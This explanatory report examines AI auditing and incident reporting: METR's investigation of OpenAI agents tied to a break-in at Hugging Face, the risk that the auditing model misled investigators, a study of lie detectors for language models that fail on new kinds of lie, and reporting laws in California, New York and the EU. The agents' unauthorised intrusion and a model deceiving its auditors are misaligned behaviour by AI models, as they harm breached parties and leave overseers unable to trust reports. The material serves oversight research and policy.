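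The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model made mistakes, such as leaving out a large amount of data from an early chart. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model, and METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had misled it. Vadlamani and colleagues raise this problem when they ask who audits an AI auditor.

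OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in a private version of the report. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

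METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent, and OpenAI provided more data when asked. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the investigators did a good job but said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. The agreed terms had excluded most of that subject. The report is useful evidence of how the agents behaved, but it can't show whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them sooner. Its two main sources also came from OpenAI, so it didn't combine the two companies' internal records.

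### When more data can replace access

An investigator who can't see inside a model may be able to compensate by making more queries, depending on the question being investigated. Goyal and colleagues found this when they simulated three kinds of audit, varying in each how many queries the auditing network could make, how large the network was and how much of the model's internal activity it could see.

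| Auditor's task | Gain from more queries | Gain from seeing inside the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the gap in average prediction between two groups | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network is fairly large | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Catch a developer who substitutes the model's response to a different input | None if the auditor sees only yes-or-no predictions; otherwise little beyond about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
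| Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie | AUROC rises by about 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | The first layer adds 0.13 on average; each further layer adds 0.01 or less |

In the first task, more queries can replace access because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate well from enough outputs. In the second task, the researchers chose substitute responses that looked plausible, so an auditor could learn nothing from the predictions alone. Part of the gain in that task came from the raw score behind the model's yes-or-no prediction, and the rest came from the model's internal layers.

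The third task used an existing dataset of replies from four openly available language models. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. On average, the auditor's AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Having 30 times as much data therefore didn't quite make up for the missing layer, although it did for one model, Mistral. The best results, around 0.98, required both more transcripts and internal access.

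These lie detectors were much less reliable on new kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, average AUROC was 0.99 for the kind of lie in the training data but only 0.67 for others. Extra training data often made detection of new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the detector learned features specific to the original lies. An auditor who tested a detector only on familiar lies could therefore badly overestimate its reliability.

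Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could use such results to negotiate. A company that won't reveal its model's internal layers could offer many more queries for a fairness audit, but extra queries would be a poor substitute for checking whether the company's answers were genuine. The first two tasks used very small classifiers, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial systems. METR's investigators couldn't use extra queries in place of internal access for the main model, because they couldn't query it at all.

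### Audits of companies and connected systems

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much broader audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would check each company's safety claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry standards. They could interview staff and examine training, computing resources and internal decisions as well as the model.

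The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. Auditors don't yet have the methods to reach the third or fourth level. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update.

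Such an audit might have examined why OpenAI's warning signs from May didn't reach the people handling the July problem. It could also have started before the break-in, whereas METR arrived afterwards. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, including METR, so they have a professional interest in seeing more of it. The proposal addresses this conflict of interest partly by calling for financial ties to be disclosed and for a separate body to oversee the auditors.

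But the deeper access mainly covers the developer's own information. The proposal lists addiction to AI and help with self-harm among the risks to audit. Auditors could check how a company responds to users in danger, but they would need records from hospitals or coroners to learn how many of those users were later hurt.

A second proposal is to audit the connections between parts. Suppose a clinic's chatbot runs on a model from another developer, and the clinic's software alerts a nurse whenever the model writes "urgent". The developer updates the model, which now writes "seek care immediately". The new model passes the developer's tests and the clinic's software works as designed, but the nurse stops getting alerts. Someone has to test the two together to find the fault.

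*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* compares this with aviation, where independent auditors must test the whole system for system-level faults. The review screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that covered connections between components, between systems, or between a system and its surroundings. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed or discussed a method without applying an existing one, and fewer than a third covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. The search ran in late 2024, so it missed later work on agents.

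The firms that build products may also lack the power to arrange such audits. The review describes Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could complain only through an online form. A customer this small has little power to insist on seeing the developer's safety tests.

### What companies have to report

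Incident-reporting laws could bring some of this evidence to a public authority without an audit. California's law is SB 53, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* gives its deadlines. The terms of New York's RAISE Act come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the EU column summarises Article 55 of the AI Act:

| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
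| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue over $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to health |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
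| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |

California's narrow definition mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, along with some dangerous deception by a model. An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told lawmakers in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED points out that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running, so the public can't know how many similar incidents other companies have kept quiet.

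The companies involved now want stronger rules. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents, and on 21 August, OpenAI asked for tougher rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a break with the usual assumption that companies prefer fewer rules.

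A broader definition alone wouldn't have revealed OpenAI's role much sooner, because OpenAI announced its involvement the day after it made the connection, well within California's usual 15 days and New York's 72 hours. A duty to report the first signs of unauthorised activity in May might have helped more, as might regular outside audits. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required annual audits. Reporting duties matter most for companies that wouldn't volunteer the information. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents of their own, and Mission Local notes that SB 53 didn't cover those either.

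None of the three laws requires the separate institutions to combine their evidence. Each puts the main reporting duty on the developer, which can report only what it has discovered. California also accepts reports from the public, according to the law firm O'Melveny, so Hugging Face or a hospital could send one. But the state doesn't require them to, and nobody has to match their reports to the developer's logs. California's bill, *SB 53*, also exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public-records law. That protects sensitive details but makes it harder for a victim to recognise its own case in a report.

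The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to a duty to share evidence. Once they apply, an institution that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident will have to inform the system's provider and the authorities. This should get a hospital's warning about a diagnostic tool to the tool's provider. The rules wouldn't help when a hospital treats someone who followed a general chatbot's advice at home, because the hospital wasn't using the chatbot and so has no duty to report the incident.

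Courts and prosecutors can order several institutions to produce records for one case, and California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the OpenAI breach. These authorities normally act only after someone has linked a harm to an AI system. Hospitals and coroners could make that link more often if they asked about chatbot use after certain injuries and deaths and recorded the answers. If the chatbot's company learned of such a case quickly, it could preserve the conversation before its normal deletion date.
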